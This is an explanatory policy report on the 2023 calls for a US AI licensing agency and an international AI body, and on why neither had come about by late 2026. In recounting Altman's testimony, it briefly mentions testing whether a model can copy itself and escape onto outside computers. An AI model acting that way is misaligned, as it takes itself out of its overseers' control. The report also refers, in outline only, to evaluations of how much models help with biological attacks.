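# Why the United States never got the AI agency and international AI bodies proposed in 2023

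## What was proposed in 2023, and what would count as carrying it out?

In 2023 the heads of several artificial intelligence (AI) companies, US senators, AI researchers and the Secretary-General of the United Nations called for two kinds of new public body to oversee the most powerful AI systems. One was a federal agency that would license such systems, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses power reactors. The other was an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear material. By early December 2026 Congress had created no such agency, and the United States belonged to no international body with power over advanced AI.

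Policymakers now usually call these systems frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and answer questions on almost any subject, whereas most earlier AI products did one job, such as recognizing faces or filtering spam.

### The spring of 2023

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, the following March. The first worries came from teachers and were about homework. *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press article, reported that within months the concern had widened to falsehoods, copyright and jobs, and that the White House had called in the chief executives of the technology companies.

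The first organized demand for a halt was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of March 22 that eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. No leading laboratory announced a pause. The letter also listed measures for lawmakers, which got much less attention at the time: regulatory authorities "dedicated to AI", tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, a system of audits and certification, and liability for harm.

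A Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, took up that second half of the letter at a hearing on May 16, 2023. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) is the transcript. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed both a licensing agency and an international body, citing the IAEA as precedent. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the pause letter, also wanted an agency. He said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally" and was concerned about release to the public without outside review. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to build on existing regulators.

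People in the room were struck by how little the parties disagreed. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear plants, which nobody may build without a license. The law firm Pillsbury listed him and three Democrats (Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker) as supporters of a federal AI agency. Durbin said he could not remember large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. He also warned that the Senate was designed to slow things down, and his warning has proved more accurate than the optimism of the time.

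The shortest of the documents, a single sentence, was released two weeks later, on May 30. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced the sentence, which began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It did not propose an agency or anything else. Its influence came from its signatories, who included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (then the three best-known developers of frontier models) and two of the most cited living computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. Meta's leaders did not sign.

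By June, well-known people had signed a statement of the problem and senators of both parties had publicly praised a proposed remedy, but there was much less legislative text. Lenhart (2023) kept a running list of bills, *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)*, until October of that year and called the result "a scattered approach". She listed four entries under new agencies. Only one would have licensed general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and it was a framework from Blumenthal and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, outlining a bill they had not yet written.

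### How a federal regulator comes into being

Under the Constitution, Congress establishes federal agencies, gives them their powers and funds them, so a president cannot create a regulator by announcing one. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's description of agencies as "creatures of statute" with no authority beyond what Congress has given them.

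The statute starts as a bill. A committee with jurisdiction over the subject normally has to approve it, and most bills fail at that stage. The House and the Senate must then pass identical text, and either the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto.

The hardest step is usually the Senate floor. A bill needs only a simple majority to pass there, but senators can filibuster it by refusing to let debate end. Ending debate takes three-fifths of the chamber, or 60 of 100 senators, a threshold the Senate set in 1975. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, opponents can filibuster first the motion to take up a bill and then the bill itself, and each time sixteen senators have to file a motion to close debate and typically wait until the second day of session afterward for a vote. Since the 1970s, senators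 have only had to threaten a filibuster, not keep talking on the floor, and almost any bill without three-fifths support fails, according to Bloomberg's *What’s the ‘Nuclear Option’ to Kill the Filibuster?* (2025). Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so in practice a new AI regulator needs votes from both.

Once created, an agency needs money, normally every year, and federal officials may not spend more than Congress has appropriated. A regulator can therefore exist in law but lack the money to do its job. Blumenthal worried about this at the May hearing, where he told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but "you guys will run circles around them" if they lacked money and scientific expertise.

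Presidents do have ways of acting alone. Richard Nixon set up the Environmental Protection Agency through a reorganization plan that took effect unless Congress objected, but the law that allowed such plans has expired. A department head can still create an office inside the department, and a president can, as Lenhart notes, set up task forces and advisory committees without Congress. These bodies can be created quickly, but they can also be moved or abolished quickly. For example, the Secretary of Homeland Security transferred the Federal Air Marshal Service out of the Transportation Security Administration in 2003 and put it back in 2005. More important for AI, an office that a president or secretary creates can use only the powers that existing law grants. An administration can hire people to test AI models right away, but it cannot authorize them to forbid a release unless a statute provides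 that power.

### How the United States joins an international body

The formal route is a treaty. The president negotiates it and the Senate votes on whether to consent, which takes two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all of them attend. The Senate consents by adopting a resolution of ratification, and the president then ratifies the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). The United States joined the IAEA this way in 1957.

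The other route is an executive agreement, which binds the country under international law as a treaty does but rests on some other legal authority of the president's. Sometimes that authority is a law that Congress has passed for the purpose. The United States joined the World Health Organization in 1948 under a joint resolution, without a two-thirds vote. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Treaties and International Agreements* (2020) notes that the distinction between treaties and executive agreements is not always clear. Executive agreements have long outnumbered treaties, according to Justia's *International Agreements Without Senate Approval*. Summit declarations are usually neither, and create no legal duty.

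The choice of route might matter less than it seems for an AI authority. ProQuest's *Treaties* explains that the House of Representatives has no vote on a treaty but does vote on any spending or change in domestic law needed to carry it out. A president could probably agree to swap test results with other governments under existing powers. Letting foreign inspectors into the data centers of private American companies would almost certainly take an act of Congress, whatever the agreement was called, and that act would have to get through the committees and win 60 votes in the Senate.

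### Licensing and its neighbors

Much of the later argument about whether the United States "regulates" frontier AI turns on a handful of terms that people use loosely.

Licensing legally requires developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain models, and they can lose that permission. For example, a company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the FDA can later withdraw its approval. Marcus had the FDA in mind when he asked for a safety review before any AI product reached 100 million people. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for each new design, and after two fatal crashes the FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX from March 2019 until November 2020.

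Pre-release review is a wider term that covers any government testing of a model before its developer releases it, whether or not the government can block the release. In drug approval, the FDA can keep a drug off the market. Its review of genetically engineered crops is weaker. Since the 1990s, companies have consulted the FDA about the safety of new varieties before selling them, but the consultation is voluntary and ends in a letter, not an approval or refusal. The phrase "the government reviews the models" could describe either kind of review.

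A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes without any law requiring it. American film studios, for example, have voluntarily submitted their movies for age ratings since 1968. The Biden administration obtained such commitments from AI companies in July 2023, and senators welcomed them at a hearing the following week, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). A company that breaks a public commitment risks embarrassment and perhaps a charge of deceiving consumers, but it can usually withdraw the commitment.

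Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Since 1978, for example, federal law has barred states from regulating airline fares and routes. Congress can decide whether to preempt state AI laws separately from whether to regulate AI. It could create an AI regulator and leave state AI laws in force, or override those laws without replacing them.

Finally, an independent agency is a federal body whose heads the president could traditionally remove only for cause, such as neglect of duty. Welch invoked this model at the May hearing, citing the commissions Congress had set up to govern the railroads and Wall Street. Since then, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the Supreme Court's nine justices have struck down the removal protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and antitrust regulator, and overruled the 1935 precedent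 behind it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the decision likely reaches any commission that issues binding rules, decides cases or sues private parties. The Federal Reserve is the exception so far. On the same day, the Court refused to let the president remove one of the Fed's governors while her case continues (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026).

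An AI licensing commission would issue binding rules and enforce them against companies, so a president could now very probably dismiss its members at will. Congress could still make it harder for one president to take control of the commission, for example by requiring a quorum or votes from both parties' appointees before it acts, though this would slow its decisions somewhat.

### Five conditions

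Given all this, a federal body would carry out the core of the 2023 proposals if it met five conditions:

1. Congress has passed a law giving it the job of overseeing frontier models.
2. It can stop a developer from releasing a model.
3. It has its own staff and its own budget.
4. It publishes the rules by which it judges a model.
5. A developer that it turns down can appeal.

The FDA's drug reviewers meet all of these criteria, and a company they refuse can take its case to a federal court of appeals. The criteria do not include independence from the president. The FDA and the FAA sit inside cabinet departments and have always issued licenses without it, and after *Slaughter* it would be odd to require it of a new agency.

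The first three conditions follow fairly directly from what Altman, Graham and Blumenthal said in May 2023. Published rules matter because Altman's version of licensing depended on specific tests that a model would have to pass, and a developer cannot prepare for a test it has never seen. Such rules also depend on the first condition, since an agency can make rules with the force of law only if Congress has granted it that power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer*. The right of appeal comes more from ordinary American practice than from anything in the 2023 proposals. Without it, permission to release a model could depend on a company's standing with the officials in office at the time.

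For an international authority the same five conditions apply, and the United States would also have to be a member.

Nothing in the United States met all five by early December 2026. The bills that would create a regulator had not become law, and the federal reviews of unreleased models that began in 2026 were based on an executive order.

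## What would the national AI agency have done?

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, drew out the plainest description of the agency at the May 2023 hearing by asking each witness for two or three reforms they would make as "queen or king for a day". After the first witness talked about transparency and governance, Kennedy told the panel, "this is your chance, folks, to tell us how to get this right".

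Sam Altman replied that he would form an agency that licensed any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He would also create safety standards that required a model to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before release, including tests of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Finally, he would require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

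Over the next four months, a software company, two dozen researchers and several groups of lawmakers published their own designs. Most used the words "license" or "commission", but the proposed bodies would have done quite different jobs.

### The three witnesses

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman which models the law should cover. Altman said the easiest rule would be a compute threshold, which applies to models trained with more than a set number of computing operations. The number would have to change over time, falling as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a rule based on what a model could do, though he thought this would be harder. He gave as off-the-cuff examples a model that can manipulate people's beliefs or behavior and one that could help create new biological agents. Less capable models, including those of startups and individual researchers, would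 come under a different set of rules.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was less consistent about whether existing models needed a license. When Lindsey Graham asked whether the tools OpenAI was creating should be licensed, he said yes. But he told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licensing for models approaching artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do at the time. The term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Under that second answer, OpenAI's own GPT-4 would not have needed a license.

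Gary Marcus wanted a broader agency, and he wanted it sooner. He told Richard Durbin that the country probably needed a Cabinet-level organization because there were many risks, a lot to keep up with and a lot of work to coordinate between agencies. As with drug approval, a developer would have to make a safety case showing outside scientists that a product's benefits outweighed its harms. Whether a product needed this review would depend on the size of its audience. The agency would also monitor products after release and could recall them. Marcus also asked for public money for research on trustworthy AI. He had current products in mind, and one that frightened him was Auto-GPT, free software that let an AI system use the internet and work with source code. Outside programmers had built it within weeks of an OpenAI release.

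Accounts of the hearing differ on whether the third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, wanted an agency too. Fox News (2023) reported that she argued against one, but ran a photo caption saying that Altman "and other witnesses" had argued in favor. Pillsbury credited "the witnesses" with proposing licenses but named only Altman and Marcus as advocates of an agency.

The Senate Judiciary Committee transcript shows that her position shifted under questioning. Her opening statement asked for "precision regulation", with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses of AI and none for the technology itself. When Graham asked whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology, she said, "I don't think so." On licenses she said, "some of them, potentially, yes". Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, then suggested that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Cory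 Booker later asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialized agency, and she answered, "Oh, absolutely." When he asked if Congress should design one, she talked mostly about giving Congress the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI, but ended with a yes.

Two witnesses are probably best counted as supporting an agency and one, from IBM, as opposing it, though she gave ground when senators pressed her. Peter Welch, who sat through the whole hearing, also counted two out of three. IBM initially wanted to leave AI to the agencies that already oversee medicine, finance, transport and other sectors, an approach that later debates treated as the main alternative to a new regulator.

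### Microsoft's three layers

Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, endorsed Altman's proposal nine days after the hearing. Its president, Brad Smith, said that new law for general-purpose models would be "best implemented by a new government agency" (Fortune, *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency*, 2023).

Microsoft set out the details in a policy paper, *Governing AI*, which divided the industry into layers and proposed rules for each. For the top layer, applications such as chatbots or a bank's lending software, Microsoft thought existing law would mostly be enough. For example, a bank may not discriminate by race when it approves mortgages, whether or not it uses AI to make the decision. But existing agencies would need more AI experts to apply these laws.

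Below the applications are the models. Developers of "highly capable" ones would need a license both to train and to deploy them. To get it, they would notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous or unexpected capabilities, have internal and external experts test it, and stop at several checkpoints along the way. After release they would have to keep monitoring the model. Microsoft proposed to begin with a compute threshold, which it called an imperfect measure of capability, and to replace it with a capability threshold "in short order". Smith expected the agency itself to define which models counted, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?*

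Microsoft's main addition was at the lowest layer, where it wanted the government to license data centers as well and have their operators help enforce the rules on models. The idea came from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to verify who their clients are and watch for suspicious transactions. A data center operator would similarly help the regulator confirm that a developer had its licenses. It might also have to report any use of computing power large enough to suggest that a major model was being trained. The regulator could then learn of an unlicensed training run from the company renting out the chips, even if the developer did not report it.

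This would have put duties on Microsoft itself, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 in a Microsoft data center near Des Moines, Iowa. It would also have made established data center companies a permanent part of the licensing system, although Microsoft said developers could qualify to run their own data centers.

### The researchers' version

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July, made the fullest case for licensing. It had 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wrote in their own names, and the paper states that readers should not assume every author agreed with all of it.

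"Frontier AI Regulation," a 2023 paper, gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate after the fact. Dangerous capabilities can appear without even the developer expecting them. Once a model is in wide use, nobody can reliably prevent its misuse. A model can also spread quickly through theft, a leak or open release, and no regulator can then recall it. The paper concluded that government would have to set safety standards, require developers to report what they were building, and make sure they met the standards.

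They described three increasingly strict options for the last of these jobs. A government could encourage voluntary certification, which they thought would not be enough. It could empower a supervisory authority to name offenders publicly, fine them or shut them out of the market, as financial regulators do. Or it could require a license.

If licensing was needed at all, the paper argued, a license for release alone might come too late, because thieves can steal a model before its release and developers use their models internally for months. The paper cited other fields where the government steps in during development. American law requires a special certificate to test an experimental aircraft, and laboratories that keep certain dangerous germs and toxins must register and accept inspections.

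Their paper also gives the best idea of what a license decision would have been about. They sorted models by assessed risk, with an example of each:

- A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions would need no special restrictions.
- An assistant that could read and summarize large amounts of scientific literature might show no severe risk but leave real uncertainty. The developer could release it with close monitoring for perhaps a year.
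- An assistant that helped design vaccines, but could also predict which versions of a pathogen would escape them, could go out with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users.
- An assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should stay unreleased, and the developer should consider deleting it.

The paper was much more tentative about where licensing should begin. It gave 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) as an example of a threshold. A developer can calculate that number before training starts, and anyone who can afford so much computing can probably afford to comply. But algorithms improve, so the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year. The paper suggested that the threshold could fall automatically to compensate, but made no firm recommendation. Some of its authors would have preferred to cover any project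 that went beyond existing models, without first assessing how dangerous it might be.

They declined to say which agency, new or existing, should do the job. They also wrote that licensing the AI systems of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk, since no general-purpose model yet appeared to have the capabilities that worried them.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a legislative proposal. Blumenthal's office published the one-page proposal as the "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act".

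Hawley co-wrote the framework, although in May he had told the witnesses that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and had suggested that Congress just let injured people sue AI companies. The framework would have an "independent oversight body" run the licensing system under strict conflict-of-interest rules, and would also let people sue companies whose AI systems harmed them. Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, would not protect AI companies.

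Developers would need a license if they built "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or if their models were used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The senators combined the approaches of Altman, who wanted to regulate powerful models, and Montgomery, who wanted to regulate risky uses. They also went further than Altman or the researchers by naming a model already on the market.

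According to the rest of the page, the oversight body would audit license applicants, report on AI's effects on employment and keep a public database of serious incidents. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and people would have a right to human review of important decisions. Congress would restrict exports of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries.

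Microsoft supported most of Blumenthal and Hawley's framework. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, the company wrote that the framework embraced many of Microsoft's own principles, but asked for more room for AI's opportunities, especially in government. Blumenthal and Hawley said they would write the legislation by the end of 2023, according to *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023), a survey of AI bills in Congress by the law firm Covington.

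### Platform regulators and a study commission

Several 2023 bills that are often listed as proposals for an AI agency had other purposes. Two of them were about the large internet companies.

Michael Bennet of Colorado and Welch, both Democrats, reintroduced their Digital Platform Commission Act two days after the May hearing. They had conceived it to regulate services that connect users with one another or with sellers, before ChatGPT existed. The new version mentioned content "primarily generated by algorithmic processes", but Lenhart doubted this changed much. She thought a service in which one person talks to a chatbot might fall outside the bill.

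Graham worked with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, on the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. Their bill did include licenses, issued by an "Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms". Each year a platform's executives would certify that it was complying with the bill's rules on competition, data protection, transparency and national security, and a platform that fell short could lose its license. Although Graham had compared AI models to nuclear plants in May, the license was for operating a dominant platform, whether or not the platform built AI models. A small company could have trained and released the most dangerous model in the world without one.

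In the House, Ted Lieu and Anna Eshoo, both California Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, proposed studying the question first. Their National AI Commission Act would have set up a commission of 20 experts, with each party choosing half. Among other things, the commission would have advised on whether an oversight body for powerful general-purpose systems was feasible. It would have had six months to produce an interim report, another six for a final one and another year for a follow-up. Even if all 20 members had been in place by the end of 2023, Congress would have waited until the end of 2024 for the final recommendations, and would then have had to pass a second law to act on them.

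### The designs compared

| Proposal | Covers | Threshold | Approval needed before | Who tests | Penalties | Independent body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony | Developers of powerful models | Capability preferred; compute easier | Release, perhaps also training | Outside auditors check results against set standards | Loss of license | Not specified |
| Marcus's testimony | Products going to a mass public | About 100 million users | Wide release | Outside scientists review the developer's safety case | Recall | No, Cabinet-level |
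| Microsoft | Model developers and data centers | Compute at first, then capability | Training and release | Internal and external experts | Enforcement partly through licensed data centers | Not specified |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Developers of models that could pose severe risks | Undecided; 10^26 operations as an example | Release, perhaps also training | Developer and outside experts | Public naming, fines, loss of license or market access | Left open |
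| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Developers of general-purpose models and of models for high-risk uses | None; GPT-4 as an example | Not specified | Developer tests; oversight body audits | Enforcement by the body; private lawsuits | Yes |
| Platform bills (Bennet–Welch; Warren–Graham) | Online platforms | Dominance of the platform (Warren–Graham) | Operating a dominant platform (Warren–Graham) | Executives certify compliance (Warren–Graham) | Loss of license (Warren–Graham) | Yes, commissions |
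| National AI Commission Act | Nobody | None | Nothing | Nobody | None | Members split evenly between the parties |

All the proposals that dealt with AI models include testing before release and a review of the results by somebody outside the company. They differ most on which models need permission. Blumenthal and Hawley would have started with GPT-4, and Marcus with any product about to reach a mass public. Altman, in his answer to Hirono, and the researchers would have waited for more dangerous models. A senator who supported "licensing AI" in 2023 could therefore have meant a permit for products already on sale or one that no company would need for years.

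Only Blumenthal and Hawley explicitly called for an independent body to license AI models. Marcus's Cabinet-level organization would have answered to the president from the start.

### A GPT-4-class model under Blumenthal–Hawley

Suppose Congress had enacted the one-page framework as written, and a company then set out to build a general-purpose model about as capable as GPT-4.

OpenAI would have had to register with the oversight body, because the senators' framework gives GPT-4 as its example of a sophisticated model. But the senators set no compute or capability threshold and did not say who would set one. A startup with a smaller, cheaper model that did nearly as well as GPT-4 could not have known whether it needed a license, and neither could a company that modified someone else's model. GPT-4 was already in wide use, and the senators did not say whether OpenAI could keep selling it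 while its application was pending.

Next, the company would have had to work out when to apply. The framework requires testing before deployment, which suggests a license before release. It has no rule about training, so the company could perhaps have trained the model before applying. Microsoft's plan would have required it to notify the regulator before a large training run.

To get the license, the company would have needed risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and a program for reporting incidents. These are all company practices, and none requires a particular result from the model. Read literally, they would have allowed a developer to qualify even if its thorough, properly documented tests found that the model gave good instructions for making a nerve agent. Altman had asked for specific tests that a model must pass. Blumenthal and Hawley may well have intended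 the same, but their page lists no tests and sets no passing score.

The oversight body could then have audited the company. The senators did not specify whether it had to do so in every case, or whether its auditors could examine the model directly or only the paperwork. They also gave no budget or staffing level, although Blumenthal had warned in May about underfunded agencies.

After the audit, the licensing body would have decided whether to grant the license. It could presumably have refused, but the framework contains no grounds for refusal, no deadline and no right of appeal. Without a deadline, an application could have sat for a year while competitors released their models. Anderljung and colleagues noted that a government can license either an activity or the organization that carries it out, and it is unclear which the framework intended. If the license covered the company, its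 next and more powerful model might have needed no new approval. Licensing each model separately would have required the body to decide how large an update could be before it counted as a new model.

Once licensed, the company could have released the model, but it would have had to disclose essential information about the training data and about the model's accuracy, limitations and safety. It would also have had to give independent researchers the data they needed to evaluate the model, and tell users that they were talking to an AI system. The senators did not say how much of the training data the company could withhold as a trade secret.

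Finally, suppose the model gave a user the wrong dose for a medicine and the user ended up in the hospital. The company would have reported the incident, and the oversight body would have entered it in the public database if it was "significant", a word the senators did not define. The patient could have sued the company, and the oversight body could also have taken action. A state attorney general might have been able to act too, but the senators said only that Congress should consider this option. They listed no fines and did not mention revoking a license, the one penalty Graham and Altman had agreed on in May.

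## Was a licensing agency the right remedy?

On the day Altman made his proposal, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank in Washington, wrote that creating a national AI regulator to issue licenses was a "seriously flawed" idea. Over the following months, critics added that licenses would protect the biggest companies, that nobody had tests to base a license on, and that any rule about which models to cover would miss some of the dangerous ones.

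### Existing regulators

The center's analyst, Hodan Omaar, argued that because AI is a general method, one agency for all AI made as little sense as one agency for all human decisions. Harm in consumer lending differs from harm in a hospital, which is why the United States has separate regulators for finance and health care. She also pointed out that Congress never created a federal internet agency or required online companies to get a license, and that existing regulators adapted. She did want Congress to act, for example by passing a national privacy law and giving existing agencies more technical expertise.

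Google took a similar position in June 2023, after the Commerce Department asked for comments on AI accountability. The company wanted a "hub-and-spoke approach" rather than a "Department of AI", according to Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and has no regulatory powers, would be the hub and advise the agencies that already oversee each industry. IBM's Christina Montgomery had opened her May testimony with much the same view.

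Medical devices are the best evidence for relying on existing regulators. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had approved by August 2024, the first in 1995. The FDA has learned, for instance, that a system trained on one group of patients may do worse on another. A new AI agency would have to learn this itself or leave medical AI to the FDA.

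But each of these agencies regulates a particular kind of product or business, such as drugs, banks or aircraft, and a general-purpose model doesn't fit any of those categories. Suppose a subscriber asks a chatbot how to make a virus spread more easily. No drug, medical device or bank is involved, so neither the FDA nor the banking regulators would have anything to review. In 2023 no agency could have required the developer to check for this danger before releasing the model.

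The Federal Trade Commission came closest to being a general regulator, and the advocacy group Consumer Reports wanted it to take that role, according to the Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?*. But the commission mostly acts against unfair or deceptive conduct after it has happened. NIST, the hub Google proposed, would have had even less power because it cannot enforce its own guidance.

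This reply is supported by the Trump administration's decision in June 2026 to restrict the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* called the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) criticized the administration for using its export control powers to impose the restrictions. Officials probably would not have needed an export law if a sector regulator had authority over the models themselves.

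The internet comparison is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the internet turned out well without a regulator. Blumenthal had told the May hearing that Congress missed its chance with social media. The existing-regulator argument seems right about most uses of AI but wrong about frontier models, which Altman wanted licensed.

### Incumbents, open models and capture

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in technology startups, was more hostile. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he compared AI executives who asked for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition. He thought licenses would give them a cartel, protected from startups and open-source competitors. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who share few of his political views, also concluded that restricting who may build advanced models "only benefits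 incumbents" in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained in *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'* that regulators would treat new AI tools as "guilty until proven innocent".

The simplest version of this argument is that a company with twenty employees cannot afford a department to deal with the regulator, while one with thousands can. Guha and colleagues, a team of lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, looked for evidence in other licensed fields and cited a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion. But that figure covers all of a drug's research and development, much of which a company would have to do even if the FDA did not exist.

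Regulatory capture, the process by which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, is harder to measure. It can happen without bribery, because a regulator often depends on companies for information and skilled staff and may gradually come to see problems as they do. Before the 737 MAX crashes, for example, the FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the plane. Licensing also gives companies a motive to influence the regulator, since those that already hold licenses gain when new ones are harder to get. Guha and colleagues called licensing "particularly susceptible to capture" and cited research that linked lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state would license health care occupations. But they also cited studies in which licensing improved the quality of previously unregulated health services.

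An AI licensing agency would probably be more vulnerable to capture by industry than most regulators. It would oversee only a few large companies, and many of the people who understood frontier models well enough to inspect them would have worked for those companies.

Open-weight developers had a separate complaint. They publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it. Microsoft's plan required a developer to keep monitoring its model after release, and both Altman and Marcus wanted the government to be able to undo a release. Nobody can monitor or recall a file that strangers have copied to their own computers. A license with these conditions might have banned open-weight frontier models in practice. Guha and colleagues thought a ban would also harm safety, because outsiders find flaws in software they can examine, and much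 of what the public knows about large models comes from open research.

Supporters of licensing replied that a threshold can exempt small companies. Anthropic (2026) proposed one in a framework published that June. Its rules would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt. This threshold answers Andreessen's objection about startups, but it offers no relief for open-weight models from a company as large as Meta. It would also exempt a small company that built a dangerous model, as the Warren–Graham platform bill would have. Guha and colleagues noted that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT.

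Another reply is that many supporters of licensing had no AI company to protect. Marcus was an academic and a critic of the industry. Yoshua Bengio, also an academic, has argued for registration and licensing of frontier development, according to *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*. Google and IBM, two of the largest incumbents, opposed a new agency. The bootlegger theory does not predict this pattern very well. But the motives of an agency's founders are weak evidence of whom it will serve twenty years later, so this reply does little to weaken the capture argument.

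Safeguards might help more. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules. Anthropic suggested paying outside evaluators from a common industry fund and assigning them to companies at random, so that no developer could choose a lenient one. Neither idea has been tried much in AI.

Critics also said that licensing would be unenforceable. Guha and colleagues expected developers abroad to evade it, much as people have evaded export controls on software. This objection seems to conflict with the claim that licenses would shut out competitors, since an unenforceable rule wouldn't exclude anyone. Both could be true if American startups obeyed the law while foreign developers ignored it, which would arguably be the worst outcome for everyone except the license holders.

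### Tests to license against

Guha and colleagues' most damaging point in 2023 was that a licensing agency would have had nothing to measure models against. *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief on their work, estimated that a dedicated agency, eligibility criteria and testing standards would take "months, if not years, to establish".

They gave several reasons. Safety tests work best when they copy the way people use a product, as a crash test imitates a common kind of collision. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know in advance what people will use it for, so a tester does not know which uses to imitate. Developers also update their models often, and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework had not specified which updates would need a new license. The FDA has begun to let makers of AI medical devices plan limited updates in advance under the original approval,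 but this is easier for a device with one job than for a frontier model with thousands.

Licensing might also have been too slow for AI. The FDA's median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018, while OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT.

New York City had already tried requiring AI tests before anyone agreed on how to do them. A city law required bias audits of AI hiring tools starting in January 2023. The city delayed enforcement twice as companies asked what the audits had to measure, and it published its final rule in April. Disputes about the requirements continued after that, even though bias in hiring is a much narrower subject than everything a frontier model might do.

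Guha and colleagues also doubted that testing a model would always address the real danger. A 2023 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that chatbots had helped students without scientific training find out how to cause a pandemic. Guha's Stanford-led team found that Wikipedia offered substantially similar pointers, and suggested that controls on laboratories and their suppliers might work better. The comparison was a fair response to the study, but it used the ChatGPT of the time and is weak evidence about models released three years later.

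In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell drew on the study of drug regulation to warn that a simple copy of the FDA's system would fit frontier AI badly, partly because it is hard to say what the product is and partly because nobody knows the full range of possible harms.

The FDA's history also suggests that an agency and a legal duty can come before detailed standards. Congress required drug companies to show that their products were safe in 1938, and that they worked in 1962, but the FDA did not define an adequate and well-controlled trial in regulation until 1970. An AI agency could have developed its tests in the same way, though in the meantime it would have had to either turn down applications on rather weak evidence or approve nearly everything.

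Testing had improved considerably by 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes experiments in which novices attempt the main steps of a simulated biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates gives an estimate of how much danger the model adds, which is the comparison that Guha and colleagues had found missing. Some developers have also published frameworks defining in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous without strong safeguards. These thresholds are an early form of pass mark, although each company sets its own.

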